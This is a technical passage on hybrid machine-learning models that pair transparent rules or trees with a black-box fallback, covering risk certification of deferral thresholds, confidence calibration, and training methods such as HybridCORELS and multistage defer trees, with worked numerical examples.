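*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the risk is too high, and certifies the thresholds where the data reject it. Any certified threshold may then be used, even one picked with the same data. The organisation in the example can therefore certify 40% and 65% coverage and then choose 65% because it costs less. The paper also describes fixed-sequence testing, which avoids dividing δ. The tester fixes an order in advance, normally from the strictest threshold to the loosest, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. In the example, this lowers the exact bound at 65% coverage to 3.9% and Hoeffding's bound to 5.06%, still just above the limit.

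The advantage of fixed-sequence testing over correcting for every threshold grows with the number of thresholds. Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, compared the two approaches on 1,102 requests to voice assistants with a risk limit of 10%. Hoeffding's bound with the correction certified 73.8% coverage, while fixed-sequence testing certified 94.0%. With small samples, the correction can make any guarantee impossible. For 134 calibration cases, 100 thresholds and δ = 0.1, the corrected Hoeffding margin alone is 16 percentage points, so a model could not be certified at a 10% limit even if it made no errors.

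Such figures are comparable only if they use the same definition of risk. Basu's risk is the share of all cases that the model decides and gets wrong, which is coverage times selective risk. By this definition, the example's risk at 80% coverage is 440 ÷ 10,000 = 4.4%, and its exact bound of 4.9% is within a 5% limit, even though the transparent model is wrong on 5.5% of the cases it decides.

Other recent methods give a weaker guarantee in return for more coverage. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2025) bounds the selective risk on average over possible calibration samples, instead of in 95% of them. It requires the number of errors among the accepted cases, minus the limit times the number of accepted cases, to be −1 or less. At 65% coverage in the example, 230 − 0.05 × 6,500 = −95, which passes. It would still pass with 320 errors, a measured risk of 4.9%, whereas the exact bound would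 then be about 5.5%, above the 5% limit. The method also covers two models in sequence, where the second may abstain too, so some cases still need a person.

The difficulty with such methods is that selective risk can rise as well as fall when the threshold becomes stricter. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that meeting the risk target on the calibration data does not establish control of the true risk if the same data were used to choose the threshold. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) claims a guarantee only in the limit of large samples and recommends checking it on many random splits. For a high-stakes hybrid, the exact bound with a short, fixed list of thresholds is easier to defend. Another option is to choose one threshold on one sample and test it on another,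 which needs no correction.

A certificate applies to a rate in a population. As *ShiftGuard* (2026) explains for image classification, the certificate does not cover individual cases or arbitrary changes in the population, so a threshold may fail under distribution shift. A certificate for selective risk also excludes the fallback's errors. In the example, the certified limit at 65% coverage is 5%, but the whole system is wrong on 7.8% of cases.

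### Calibration, small leaves and rare rules

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 90% of the predictions it makes with 90% confidence should be correct. Chow's rule compares a probability with a cost, so it needs calibrated confidence, at least near the threshold. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls the rule optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which never happens in practice. The guarantee behind a certified threshold doesn't depend on calibration, because the test counts actual errors. Poor confidence scores reduce the share of cases the transparent model can decide, but the guarantee still holds.

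A calibrated confidence score can still be useless for deferral. A model that gave 89.2% confidence to all 10,000 cases in the example would be perfectly calibrated, since it is right on 8,920 of them, but no threshold could separate the easy cases from the hard ones. Torabian and Urner (2024) add in *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* that calibration does not imply accuracy and is hard to verify from finite data.

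The confidence of trees and rule lists is least reliable when it is based on few training cases. If five training cases reach a leaf and all have the same outcome, the leaf's purity is 100%. But if the leaf's prediction is right 75% of the time, all the cases will match it in nearly a quarter of samples of five, and in fewer than one in a million samples of 50.

Searching for good rules makes the problem worse. Suppose an algorithm examines 1,000 candidate rules that each cover ten training cases and are each right 70% of the time. By chance, about 28 of them will get all ten cases right, and an algorithm that selects for accuracy will choose from those 28. Obregon describes this problem in *RCProb* (2026) for RuleCOSI+, an earlier method that extracts a short set of rules from a tree ensemble and takes each rule's confidence from its training cases. Obregon's version smooths the estimates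 during the search and again for the final rules. On 23 datasets it reduced log-loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions, by a median of 71.9% for rules taken from random forests. How well the rules classified cases did not change significantly.

A confidence threshold puts these doubtful leaves at the front of the queue. A leaf with five correct cases out of five ranks above one with 940 out of 1,000, although the evidence for the second is far better. Smoothing the estimates can correct the order, and there are three common methods:

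- Laplace smoothing adds one imaginary case of each outcome. The small leaf's confidence falls from 100% to 6/7, or 86%, while the large leaf's stays at 94%. With a threshold of 90%, the system now defers the small leaf and keeps the large one.
- The m-estimate adds m imaginary cases with the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives a rule of thumb in which about ten of them have the positive outcome. If half of all cases are positive, m is 20 and a leaf with five positives out of five gets (5 + 10) ÷ (5 + 20) = 60%. If only a tenth are positive, m is 100 and the leaf gets 14%, so it no longer predicts the positive outcome at all.
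- Curtailment ignores the small leaf and uses the proportion from its nearest ancestor in the tree with at least m cases.

Another approach is to recalibrate the finished model on held-out data. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from the raw score to the observed frequencies, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. *Well-Calibrated Probabilistic Predictive Maintenance using Venn-Abers* (2023) reports that single decision trees for predicting machine faults were very overconfident. Isotonic regression and a related method, Venn-Abers, largely removed the overconfidence, and Platt scaling left the trees slightly overconfident. Platt scaling and isotonic regression keep the order of the scores, apart from ties, so neither can move the leaf with 940 out of 1,000 above the leaf with five out of five, and smoothing has to come first.

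Held-out data cannot validate a very rare rule either. Certifying with 95% confidence that a rule's error rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 held-out cases, all error-free. A rule that applies to one case in a thousand gets about ten of the 10,000 cases in the example. Its errors also barely affect the certificate for the whole transparent model, since three mistakes in ten would add less than 0.05 percentage points to a selective risk of 3.5%. A certified model can therefore contain a bad rule, and the people it applies to would have a far higher error rate than the certified one. The simplest protection is to set a minimum number of held-out cases per rule or leaf and defer all cases covered by those that fall short.

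## Training rules that take over part of a black box's work

A confidence threshold can only sort the rules, leaves or scores of an existing transparent model. That model was trained to be accurate on every case, including the ones it will later defer, so it may have used some of its few rules on cases that end up with the black box. Several algorithms avoid this waste by choosing rules for the cases they will actually decide. Most of them need only the record, the true outcome and the black box's prediction for each training case. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, point out that the owner of a black box can therefore keep its workings secret from whoever trains the rules.

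### What the training minimises

Ferry and colleagues write the goal of rule-based hybrids as a sum to make as small as possible:

system error + λ × number of rules + β × deferral rate

Wang subtracts a reward for coverage, whereas this formula adds a penalty for deferral. The two totals differ by a constant, so the same model minimizes both.

Each weight is a price in units of error. With 10,000 training cases and λ = 0.001, every extra rule costs as much as ten errors. With β = 0.02, every deferred case costs 0.02 of an error, so β does the work that the deferral cost c does in Chow's rule. Together they determine when a new rule is worth having. If the rule takes over n deferred cases out of N, it lowers the total when

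rule's errors − black box's errors on the same cases < β × n − λ × N

With these weights, a rule that covers 1,500 cases is worth adding if it makes fewer than 20 errors more than the black box does on them (30 − 10). A rule that covers 500 cases has to make fewer errors than the black box, and one that covers 100 has to make at least nine fewer. A very large β sends every case to the rules, and a very large λ removes all the rules, so the black box decides every case. If λ is zero, the search can add many long rules that fit a handful of training cases perfectly and fail on new ones. Wang and Lin penalize each condition instead of each rule, which discourages long rules as well as long lists.

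A user cannot choose a particular coverage by setting β, the penalty on deferral. Ferry and colleagues raised β in small steps on the Adult Income data, 1994 census records labeled by whether income exceeds $50,000, and coverage under Wang's method jumped from zero to about half when β passed roughly 0.01. They attribute this to the random search and the complexity of the objective, but such a jump can occur even with a perfect search. Suppose, ignoring λ, that the best available hybrids are wrong on 15.0% of cases at zero coverage, 15.5% at 30% coverage and 15.6% at 50%. Below β = 0.012 the pure black box has the lowest total of error and deferral penalty, and above it the hybrid with 50% coverage does. The hybrid with 30% coverage never has the lowest total, although it is the most accurate of the three for a lender who needs at least 20% coverage.

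Training with a penalty on deferrals can miss some of the best trade-offs. Schwartz and colleagues construct a dataset of only seven points on which this happens and show that the loss from relying on a penalty can be substantial. A hard limit on deferrals reaches every best trade-off but is usually harder to compute. In their experiments with trees, the two approaches ended up within 0.3 points of each other on the overall score.

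### Hybrid rule sets: a guided random search

Wang's hybrid, which tries positive rules, then negative rules, then the black box, is hard to train because the number of possible rule sets doubles with every candidate rule. With 300 candidates there are 2³⁰⁰ sets, so the algorithm searches at random, with some guidance:

1. A standard mining program lists the combinations of conditions that occur often in the data. The algorithm discards any that cover too few cases. With λ = 0.01, a rule that covers less than about 1% of the training cases cannot pay for itself even if it corrects the black box on every one of them.
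2. The search starts with no rules, which is the black box alone.
3. At each step the algorithm picks one of three aims with about equal probability. To simplify the model it removes a rule, and to raise coverage it adds one.
4. If the aim is fewer errors, it picks a training case that the system gets wrong. When the black box made the error, the only remedy is a new rule that gives the right answer, since the black box is fixed. When a positive rule wrongly caught a negative case, the algorithm removes that rule. When a negative rule caught a positive case, it either removes the rule or adds a positive one, which takes priority.
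5. The algorithm keeps a change that lowers the total. It sometimes keeps one that raises the total too, with probability e^(−increase ÷ temperature), because a search that only ever improves can get stuck.

The temperature falls as the search proceeds. At a temperature of 0.001, the algorithm accepts a change that raises the total by 0.001 about 37% of the time. At 0.0001, it accepts the same change about once in 22,000 tries.

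The best total found so far also limits how large a model is worth trying. Error and deferral cost cannot be negative, so a total of 0.16 with a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule excludes any model with more than 16 rules. The limit falls as the search finds lower totals.

A method like this does not prove that its rules are the best, and two runs with identical settings can end with different rules and different coverage. It can still find very short models. On census data, one hybrid that Wang and Lin trained this way has only two rules, both of which predict an income below $50,000. One applies to anyone aged 41 or under who has no capital gains, works under 40 hours a week and is not married to a civilian spouse. The two rules cover 71.6% of the test cases. The hybrid classifies 85.0% of all test cases correctly, against 85.6% for the AdaBoost black box alone. All predictions of a higher income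 come from AdaBoost, so the hybrid gives no readable reason for them.

### Linear models with two thresholds

Wang and Lin also train a hybrid that uses a weighted sum of features instead of rules. The system predicts "positive" if the sum reaches an upper threshold θ₊, predicts "negative" if it is at or below a lower threshold θ₋, and defers in between. The deferred cases again fall in a band around a scorecard's cut-off, but training now sets the weights and both thresholds together, taking the black box's predictions into account.

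If the black box predicts "positive" for a case, the system outputs "positive" unless the sum falls to θ₋ or below. The upper threshold makes no difference, because a case in the band gets "positive" from the black box and a case above the band gets it from the linear model. By the same reasoning, only θ₊ matters if the black box predicts "negative". Each training case therefore adds one ordinary loss term, measured from the threshold that matters for it. Wang and Lin add these losses to a penalty on the size of the weights and a penalty on the gap θ₊ − θ₋.

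The resulting function is convex, so standard gradient methods can minimise it without getting stuck at a low point that isn't the lowest. Training on 80,755 records of police stops in New York took about two and a half minutes, compared with 42 minutes for hybrid rule sets.

The algorithm minimises a smooth or piecewise-linear loss in place of the error count, and the gap between thresholds in place of the deferral rate. Gaps of the same width can contain many cases or few. In Wang and Lin's census model the thresholds are 0.70 and 1.98, a gap of 1.28, and the linear part covers 39.0% of cases. In their model of juvenile delinquency the gap is 0.95 and the linear part covers 85.5%. Anyone who needs a given coverage has to try several penalties and count the cases covered under each.

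Linear hybrids also tend to be longer. Wang and Lin found that these hybrids generally needed more non-zero weights than the rule sets needed conditions. For text, Wang and Lin allowed up to 80 weights, which leaves the model only partly transparent. The explanations can also be unhelpful. In their model for predicting whether readers will find a Yelp review useful, every weight is positive, so a review with none of the listed words scores zero. That is below the lower threshold of 0.16, so the model calls the review not useful, and the writer learns only that certain words were missing.

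### One rule list that yields several hybrids

*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) addresses the problem that nobody knows in advance how much accuracy a user would give up for a readable reason. It proposes the Companion Rule List, an ordered list of rules in which the black box can take over after any rule. A list of four rules gives the user four hybrids to choose from, each with rules covering more cases than the one before, plus the option of using the black box alone.

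Pan and colleagues trained a set of these rules on survey data to predict whether children will commit delinquent acts. The second rule, for example, predicts delinquency for boys who have tried smoking. The last column below gives the total accuracy the whole system loses as each rule is added. Each rule's loss is its coverage times how much less accurate it is than the black box.

| Rules in use | Coverage | Newest rule's accuracy on its cases | Black box's accuracy on the same cases | System accuracy lost, points |
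|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 0 |
| 2 | 90.3% | 66.0% | 69.7% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 97.1% | 61.8% | 67.3% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 99.7% | 52.4% | 71.4% | 1.11 |

The first rule gives 84% of the children a readable decision with no loss of accuracy. The fourth rule adds 2.6 percentage points of coverage, but it is right little more than half the time on the children it takes over, compared with 71% for the black box. The whole system loses little accuracy because the fourth rule takes over so few children.

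To train such a list, Pan and colleagues plot the system's accuracy against coverage, join the points with straight lines and maximise the area underneath, minus a penalty for each rule. For a list with M rules, the area is

½ × Σ (Aₘ + Aₘ₋₁) × (Tₘ − Tₘ₋₁), summed over m = 1 to M

where Aₘ is the system's accuracy and Tₘ its coverage when the first m rules are in use. They illustrate the idea with a credit model in which one rule covers 40% of applicants and costs 0.2 points of accuracy, two rules cover 70% and cost 0.3, and the full list covers everyone and costs 2.8. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the loss is 0.04 + 0.075 + 0.465 = 0.58 points. Four fifths of it comes from the stretch between 70% and 100% coverage. The area counts all levels equally, so the training works hard on that stretch even if no lender would ever go beyond 70%.

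The search resembles Wang's. It starts with three rules and repeatedly adds, removes, swaps or replaces a rule, for 50,000 steps. Pan and colleagues then tested whether it helps to take the black box into account when training the rules. They compared their lists with lists from CORELS and SBRL, two algorithms that ignore the black box, and attached a random forest to all three. Their lists had a larger area than those from CORELS on all eight datasets, by 0.4 to 2.4 points, and a larger area than those from SBRL on seven, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. This modest advantage probably isn't due to careless tuning of the other two algorithms, because Pan and colleagues chose the settings for CORELS and SBRL by their accuracy on the test data, which if anything favors them.

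Pan and colleagues also asked 154 people, mostly students, to choose between a rule and a black box when shown the estimated accuracy of each. About 80% accepted the rule when it was up to 4% less accurate in relative terms. Roughly another fifth abandoned it at 5%, yet at least 30% still preferred it at a loss of 25%. They conclude that the user should choose case by case. That suits a doctor who wants a second opinion, but it suits a lender or a court less well, because two people with identical records could be treated differently depending on which officer handled the file. Such an organisation would have to fix one switching point for everybody, and the list would then work like any other hybrid.

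### An exhaustive search with a coverage requirement

CORELS, published in 2017, finds the best possible rule list from a given set of candidate rules and proves it optimal. Ferry and colleagues adapted it to hybrids as HybridCORELS. With 300 candidates there are about 7.9 billion ordered lists of four rules and more than two trillion of five, too many to score individually, so the algorithm uses branch and bound. It starts from the empty list and adds one rule at a time to the end. Before extending a list further, it calculates the lowest total that any longer list that starts with the same rules could reach. If that is worse than the best total found so far, it discards the list and every list that begins with it.

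The calculation relies on errors that nothing can undo. A later rule cannot change the decisions of the rules before it. Some errors among the remaining cases are also unavoidable, because two people can have identical records and different outcomes, and any model gets at least one of them wrong. The lowest possible total is therefore

(errors of the rules so far + unavoidable errors among the remaining cases) ÷ N + λ × (number of rules so far + 1)

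In an example with 1,000 training cases and a penalty of λ = 0.01 per rule, the best total so far is 0.150. A list of three rules has made 90 errors, and at least 25 more are unavoidable among the cases it has not reached, because some identical records have different labels. Any extension of this list has at least four rules, so its total is at least 0.115 + 0.040 = 0.155, and the algorithm can skip all extensions. The bound leaves out the black box's errors because later rules could in principle correct all of them.

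HybridCORELS controls coverage with a required minimum instead of a penalty. The builder sets the minimum, such as 60% of the training cases, and the algorithm accepts a list as the new best only if it covers that many. It still extends lists that fall short, so the requirement does not disturb the search. Ferry and colleagues keep a tiny coverage penalty β, smaller than the penalty for a single error, so that coverage only breaks ties between otherwise equal lists. In their experiments, coverage on the training data was very close to the minimum, and coverage on the test data was close to coverage on the training data.

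### What the optimality certificate covers

When the search runs to the end, it proves that no list built from the candidate rules, with at least the required coverage on the training data, has a lower total. This rules out an unlucky search as the cause of a disappointing hybrid, but the proof covers only those candidate rules and that training data.

In their experiments, Ferry and colleagues mined candidate rules with one or two conditions that held for at least 1% of the records, added the negations, and kept the 300 that covered the most cases, or 230 on COMPAS. A proof of optimality therefore doesn't rule out a better list that uses a three-condition rule or an age band that wasn't created when the data were prepared. They also limited each search to an hour of computing time and 8 gigabytes of memory. A branch-and-bound search that stops early returns the best list it has found, without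 proof that nothing better exists.

The proof covers only the training data, so it does not guarantee the rules' error rate or coverage on new cases, and the held-out tests used for a threshold are still necessary. It also takes the black box as given, so *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes it as a certificate for the interpretable component. The whole system could still improve with a different black box, or with a black box and rules trained together. Ferry and colleagues leave joint training as an open problem because it would require a single mathematical formulation of both parts and would tie the method to one kind of black box.

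*Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) aims for a different kind of guarantee, on how many cases the transparent part decides and how accurate the system is. Each case goes first to a short decision list, which is meant to give simple, sufficient explanations that people can act on. Schwartz and colleagues explain that a sufficient explanation determines the prediction, so everyone with the same explanation gets the same result. An applicant whom a rule refuses for having an income under a stated amount and no collateral can then work out what to change, provided no earlier rule applies. A local approximation of a black box doesn't give this assurance, because nobody knows how far from the applicant's own record it stays accurate.

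### Training the rules before or after the black box

Wang trains the black box first and then the rules. Pan and colleagues do the same, as do Wang and Lin. Ferry and colleagues built two versions of HybridCORELS, one that trains the black box first and one that trains the rules first.

If the black box is trained first, the rules can be chosen to correct it, because the algorithm can calculate that a certain rule would fix 40 errors and introduce 15. An organisation can also add rules to a black box it already runs, without retraining it. But if the rules are learned on the same data as the black box, hardly any may look competitive, because a large forest gets nearly all of its training cases right, even where it has merely overfitted. Ferry and colleagues trained both parts on the same 60% of the data and chose the settings on another 20%. A more careful method is to train several copies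 of the black box, each without a different part of the data, and to predict each case with the copy that was trained without it.

If the rules are trained first, the black box's errors are not yet known. The algorithm therefore treats the black box as right on every deferred case, except where identical records make an error unavoidable. Under that assumption a rule can never reduce the error, and each one adds a penalty of λ, so the best list is empty unless a minimum coverage is required. The algorithm then adds rules only to reach that minimum. The certificate is also weaker, because it shows only that the rules would be optimal if the black box made no avoidable errors. That condition is far from met on COMPAS, where a good hybrid is wrong on nearly a third of people. Counting the unavoidable errors still helps. When Ferry and colleagues left the count out and chose rules only for their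 own accuracy, the hybrids were no longer competitive at medium and high coverage.

Training the rules first fixes which cases they cover, so the black box can specialise in the rest. It still trains on all the cases, but each deferred case gets e^α times the weight of a covered one. The table shows the deferred cases' resulting share of the total training weight.

| α | Weight of a deferred case | Deferred cases' share of the weight at 50% coverage | At 95% coverage |
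|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 13% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88% | 28% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

At high coverage, there may be too few deferred cases to train the black box on them alone, although that would be simpler. At 95% coverage, the COMPAS training data has about 250 deferred cases and the Adult Income data about 1,950. With α = 10, the black box in effect learns only from these cases and can memorise them, whereas with α = 1 it still learns general patterns from the other 95%.

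Ferry and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 10 with five levels of coverage and three kinds of black box. The datasets were COMPAS, Adult Income and ACS Employment, which records whether each of 203,358 people in Texas has a job. Specialisation improved the black box's test accuracy on the deferred cases most often when α was 1 or 2. With AdaBoost and α = 2, it did so in 93% of the experiments. Gains were small at low coverage, where the deferred cases already make up most of the data. At 95% coverage on Adult Income, heavy specialisation caused overfitting.

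The largest improvement in the black box's accuracy on deferred cases was 2.27 percentage points, on ACS Employment at 95% coverage. The black box decides only 5% of cases there, so the whole system gained about 0.11 points. Specialisation matters more for the people whose cases are deferred than for overall accuracy, which is a good reason to do it, since those people get no readable explanation.

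### How the four methods compare

Ferry and colleagues gave all the methods the same candidate rules, the same kinds of black box and about 100 combinations of settings each. Both versions of HybridCORELS matched or beat hybrid rule sets and Companion Rule Lists on every dataset and black box, except for the rules-first version on ACS Employment above 85% coverage. The table lists one example of each method from that dataset, all trained on the same split with AdaBoost as the black box.

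| Method | Rules | Coverage | System accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid rule set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

Ferry and colleagues picked these examples for having the best test accuracy between 60% and 80% coverage, so all four figures are somewhat inflated. The last three models are within 0.3 points of one another and share several rules, such as one predicting that older women do not have a job. The exhaustive search helps mainly by giving control over coverage and producing short lists, and less by improving accuracy. The two-rule model is the easiest to read but has the lowest accuracy and coverage of the four.

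On COMPAS the order of training made more difference. The hybrids that were more accurate than the black box alone came mainly from training the rules first, even though rules trained first cannot be chosen to correct the black box's known errors. Ferry and colleagues do not explain this result but suggest it for further study. One possible reason is that rules chosen to correct a black box on its training data also fit some of the chance patterns in that data.

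### A guarantee with a best level of coverage

The theory that some intermediate coverage gives the strongest guarantee comes from Ferry and colleagues' 2023 preprint. Besides assuming that a perfect hybrid exists, it supposes that training finds one with no errors on M training cases. The question is how likely it is that this hybrid's true error rate exceeds some tolerance ε. Suppose that the covered region is known in advance and has coverage C, and that training can choose from S simple models and K complex ones. Apart from two corrections that only lower it, the bound on that probability is

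K × (C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))^M + S × ((1 − C) + Ce^(−ε))^M

The K term covers the black box. If a complex model is wrong on more than a share ε of deferred cases, the probability that it makes no errors on m of them is at most e^(−εm). Each training case is deferred with probability 1 − C, so averaging over the number of the M cases that are deferred gives the expression in brackets. Multiplying by K accounts for the possibility that any of the K complex models avoided errors by chance. The S term applies the same reasoning to the simple models on the covered cases.

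Raising coverage increases one term and decreases the other, because it leaves fewer cases for detecting a bad black box and more for detecting bad rules. The sum is therefore smallest at an intermediate coverage, which Ferry and colleagues call the "sweet spot". They calculated it using trees three questions deep over 200 yes-or-no features as the simple models. There are about 3.1 × 10¹⁸ such trees. Since the bound depends on ε, they compared the area under it for ε from 0 to 1. The sweet spot moved to lower coverage when the set of complex models was larger, because a more flexible black box needs more cases, and to higher coverage when there was more training data.

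Ferry and colleagues warn against using these calculated values to choose coverage. The bound is loose for black boxes of realistic size. For example, a forest of 100 trees with 100 questions each, chosen from 200 features, can take at least 200^10,000 forms. With 10,000 training cases and 50% coverage, the bound on the probability is then far above 1 even for ε = 1, so it guarantees nothing.

The sweet spot comes partly from the way the proof works. The proof counts a hybrid as a failure if either part is wrong on more than a share ε of its own cases. Rules that decide 1% of cases can add at most one percentage point to the system's error, yet the proof counts bad rules there as just as much of a failure as a bad black box. The bound also becomes useless at exactly 0% and 100% coverage, where standard theory gives good guarantees for a single model. Because the bound is useless at both ends,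 its best value falls in between for any dataset.

The better evidence for a sweet spot is experimental and comes from COMPAS, where the rules-first hybrids consistently did best at intermediate coverage. Ferry and colleagues trained HybridCORELS on all three datasets at 12 minimum levels of coverage, from 10% to 97.5%, and kept the hybrids that no other beat on both accuracy and coverage on the validation data. They then measured these hybrids again on test data not used in the selection, since the best of many results on one sample is partly due to luck.

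## Training decision trees that can defer

In a hybrid rule list, the deferred region is whatever the rules leave over. A defer tree marks that region explicitly, because some of its leaves hold a class and others hold the instruction "defer". Training has to choose the tree's questions and decide which leaves should predict. Heile and colleagues do both by looking for the tree with the lowest total of

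errors + η × deferred cases + τ × splits

The errors are counted for the whole system, including the fallback's errors on deferred cases. A split is one question in the tree. The formula has the same parts as the one for rule lists but uses numbers of cases instead of shares, so η corresponds to β, and τ equals λ times the number of training cases.

### What a leaf costs

Suppose 4,000 past loan applicants reach the same leaf, of whom 3,400 repaid and 600 defaulted. The black box is wrong about 300 of them, and η is 0.05. The leaf can hold one of three labels:

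- Predicting repayment costs 600, one for each applicant who defaulted.
- Predicting default costs 3,400.
- Deferring costs 300 + 0.05 × 4,000 = 500.

Deferring gives the lowest loss here, and continues to until η reaches (600 − 300) ÷ 4,000 = 0.075. Above that value, the leaf should predict repayment.

The algorithm then checks whether a question would do better than a single leaf. In this example, the question is whether the applicant missed a payment last year.

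| Group | Repaid / defaulted | Cost of predicting repayment | Cost of deferring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 2,900 / 100 | 100 | 80 + 150 = 230 | predict repayment |
| Missed payment | 500 / 500 | 500 | 220 + 50 = 270 | defer |

The two lower-penalty choices add up to 370. If τ is 2, the total is 372 instead of 500, so the algorithm keeps the split. Errors rise from 300 to 320, but the number of people who get an unreadable decision falls from 4,000 to 1,000.

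### How much the search should know about the fallback

The hard part of training is choosing the questions, since finished leaves are easy to label. Heile and colleagues use the same search as for their single trees, which scores each question by the quick trees grown beneath it, but they let any leaf defer. They choose the questions within the quick trees by how well these separate the outcomes, without regard to the fallback, so the fallback affects the search only through the loss at each leaf.

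Schwartz and colleagues tried taking the black box into account earlier, while training the tree. One of their methods is an exhaustive search that includes a penalty for deferral when it scores each leaf. Another changes the measure that CART uses to choose questions. CART looks for groups in which one outcome dominates, and the new measure also favours groups in which the black box is usually right. The new measure needs only four counts, one for each combination of true outcome and black-box prediction, so the method takes no longer than CART. If the black box's true positive rate in a group exceeds its false positive rate by no more than the deferral penalty, the new measure gives the same value as CART's.

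Neither method did consistently better on real data than converting a finished CART tree, as described earlier. Schwartz and colleagues explain this with a theorem. It assumes that the black box is equally accurate in every region and that CART has found the best tree without deferral, with an error rate of R. At any deferral rate, the converted tree's error is then at most R × (1 − 2R) above that of the best possible defer tree, provided both may mix trees to reach that rate. This limit is 4.5 percentage points for R = 5%, and its maximum is 12.5 points, at R = 25%.

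That limit is far looser than the differences of about half a point that they measured, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem. Schwartz and colleagues did find exceptions. Both deferral-aware methods beat the conversion on an artificial dataset they built, where the black box was much better in some regions than in others. On three logic puzzles known as the MONK problems, the exhaustive search won because no single question helps predict the answer on its own. It also ran out of memory on the two largest of their 20 datasets. For most tabular datasets, converting a CART tree is a sensible first attempt. A more elaborate search is worth trying if the black box's error rate varies widely from leaf to leaf.

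### Why growing the tree further does not help

In the loan example, a black box still makes the decisions for 1,000 applicants. Heile and colleagues prove that if the tree is already optimal, adding questions below those applicants' leaf until the tree can decide them too cannot lower the total.

The proof imagines an exchange. Take the "defer" leaf out and put in its place any tree with L leaves that predicts every case. The exchange saves η for each case in the leaf, adds τ for each of the L − 1 new splits, and replaces the black box's errors with the new tree's errors. The original total was the lowest possible, so the exchange cannot reduce it. Therefore

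new tree's errors − black box's errors ≥ η × cases in the leaf − τ × (L − 1)

With 1,000 cases, η = 0.05 and τ = 2, the right-hand side is 50 − 2 × (L − 1). A replacement with 11 leaves would make at least 30 more errors than the black box. A replacement that made as many errors as the black box would need at least 26 leaves, because a smaller one would have improved the objective and the optimal tree would already contain it.

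This applies only to the training total, so a larger tree could still do better on new cases. In practice, the search also does not prove that its tree is optimal.

Adding a second tree can be worthwhile even when growing the first one further is not, because several leaves can share the second tree. Suppose the first tree has two "defer" leaves with 1,000 cases each, and one tree with 31 leaves would make as many errors as the black box on both groups. Growing a copy of that tree under either leaf adds 60 to the penalty for splits and removes 50 from the penalty for deferrals, so neither copy is worthwhile. Sending both groups to a single copy also adds 60 for splits but removes 100 for deferrals.

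With only one "defer" leaf and the same fallback and penalties, a second tree would not improve on an optimal first tree. In practice, both the fallback and the penalties can change between trees. Each new tree also starts with a fresh depth limit, which was ten levels in Heile and colleagues' experiments.

### Training the trees in sequence

Heile and colleagues call such a sequence a Multistage Defer Tree. One of their examples predicts whether demand for rental bikes will exceed the median. Two leaves of its first tree lead to the second tree, and three leaves of the second lead to XGBoost. The training goes as follows:

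1. Give every training case a weight of 1 and fit a fallback, such as XGBoost.
2. Fit a defer tree as if its deferred cases would go to that fallback.
3. Collect the cases that every tree so far has deferred. If the new tree has not reduced their number, drop it and stop. If no cases remain, keep the tree and stop.
4. Lower the weights of the cases that the trees already decide. As an option, reduce τ in proportion to the total weight, so that a split costs 0.6 instead of 2 if the weights now add up to 30% of the original total.
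5. Fit a new fallback with these weights and go back to step 2, up to a maximum number of trees. Heile and colleagues allowed six.
6. After the last tree, fit the final fallback with the latest weights.

The algorithm trains the first tree as if its deferred cases went straight to XGBoost, but in the finished system they go to the second tree. Heile and colleagues therefore tried refitting each tree, once the whole sequence was trained, against the trees that follow it. This clearly improved accuracy on some datasets, such as Tic-tac-toe, but reduced it on several others, so they left the step optional.

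They also tested the safeguard mentioned earlier, in which a copy of the black box trained without a case predicts that case. With it, accuracy was the same on one of the six datasets they report and slightly lower on the other five. On Bike it was 94.3% instead of 94.9%. The differences are small, but they suggest the safeguard isn't always worth the extra training when the algorithm reweights the cases and refits the fallback at each stage.

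### Weighting cases by their distance from the deferred region

A simpler version of step 4 would give every decided case a weight of zero. If the fallback also stayed fixed, each new tree would lower the total by exactly the amount it saves compared with deferring every case that reaches it. Heile and colleagues give up this neat accounting to avoid overfitting, as Ferry and colleagues did with rule lists. In their formula a deferred case keeps a weight of 1, and any other case gets

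weight = (1 − μ) × (1 + distance)^(−γ)

The distance is the smallest change to the person's record that would make every tree trained so far defer it. The setting μ, between 0 and 1, lowers the weights of all decided cases equally, and γ controls how quickly their weights fall with distance. When γ is zero, all decided cases have the same weight, as in Ferry and colleagues' method. When μ is 1, only the deferred cases count.

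The algorithm measures each numerical feature by its rank in the training data so that it can add up changes in features with different units, such as age and income. A move from the 22nd to the 40th percentile of either feature counts as 0.18. A categorical feature, such as marital status, adds 0.5 if its value excludes the person from the region. Features that the region does not restrict add nothing. If the region has several separate parts, the algorithm uses the distance to the nearest one.

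Suppose the trees defer everyone aged 25 or under with at least one prior crime. A 30-year-old man with two priors would have to differ only in age to be deferred, a distance of 0.18. A 60-year-old man with no priors would have to differ by 0.73 in age and 0.25 in priors, a total distance of 0.98. With μ = 0.2, their weights are as follows.

| γ | Man of 30 with two priors | Man of 60 with no priors |
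|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.003 |

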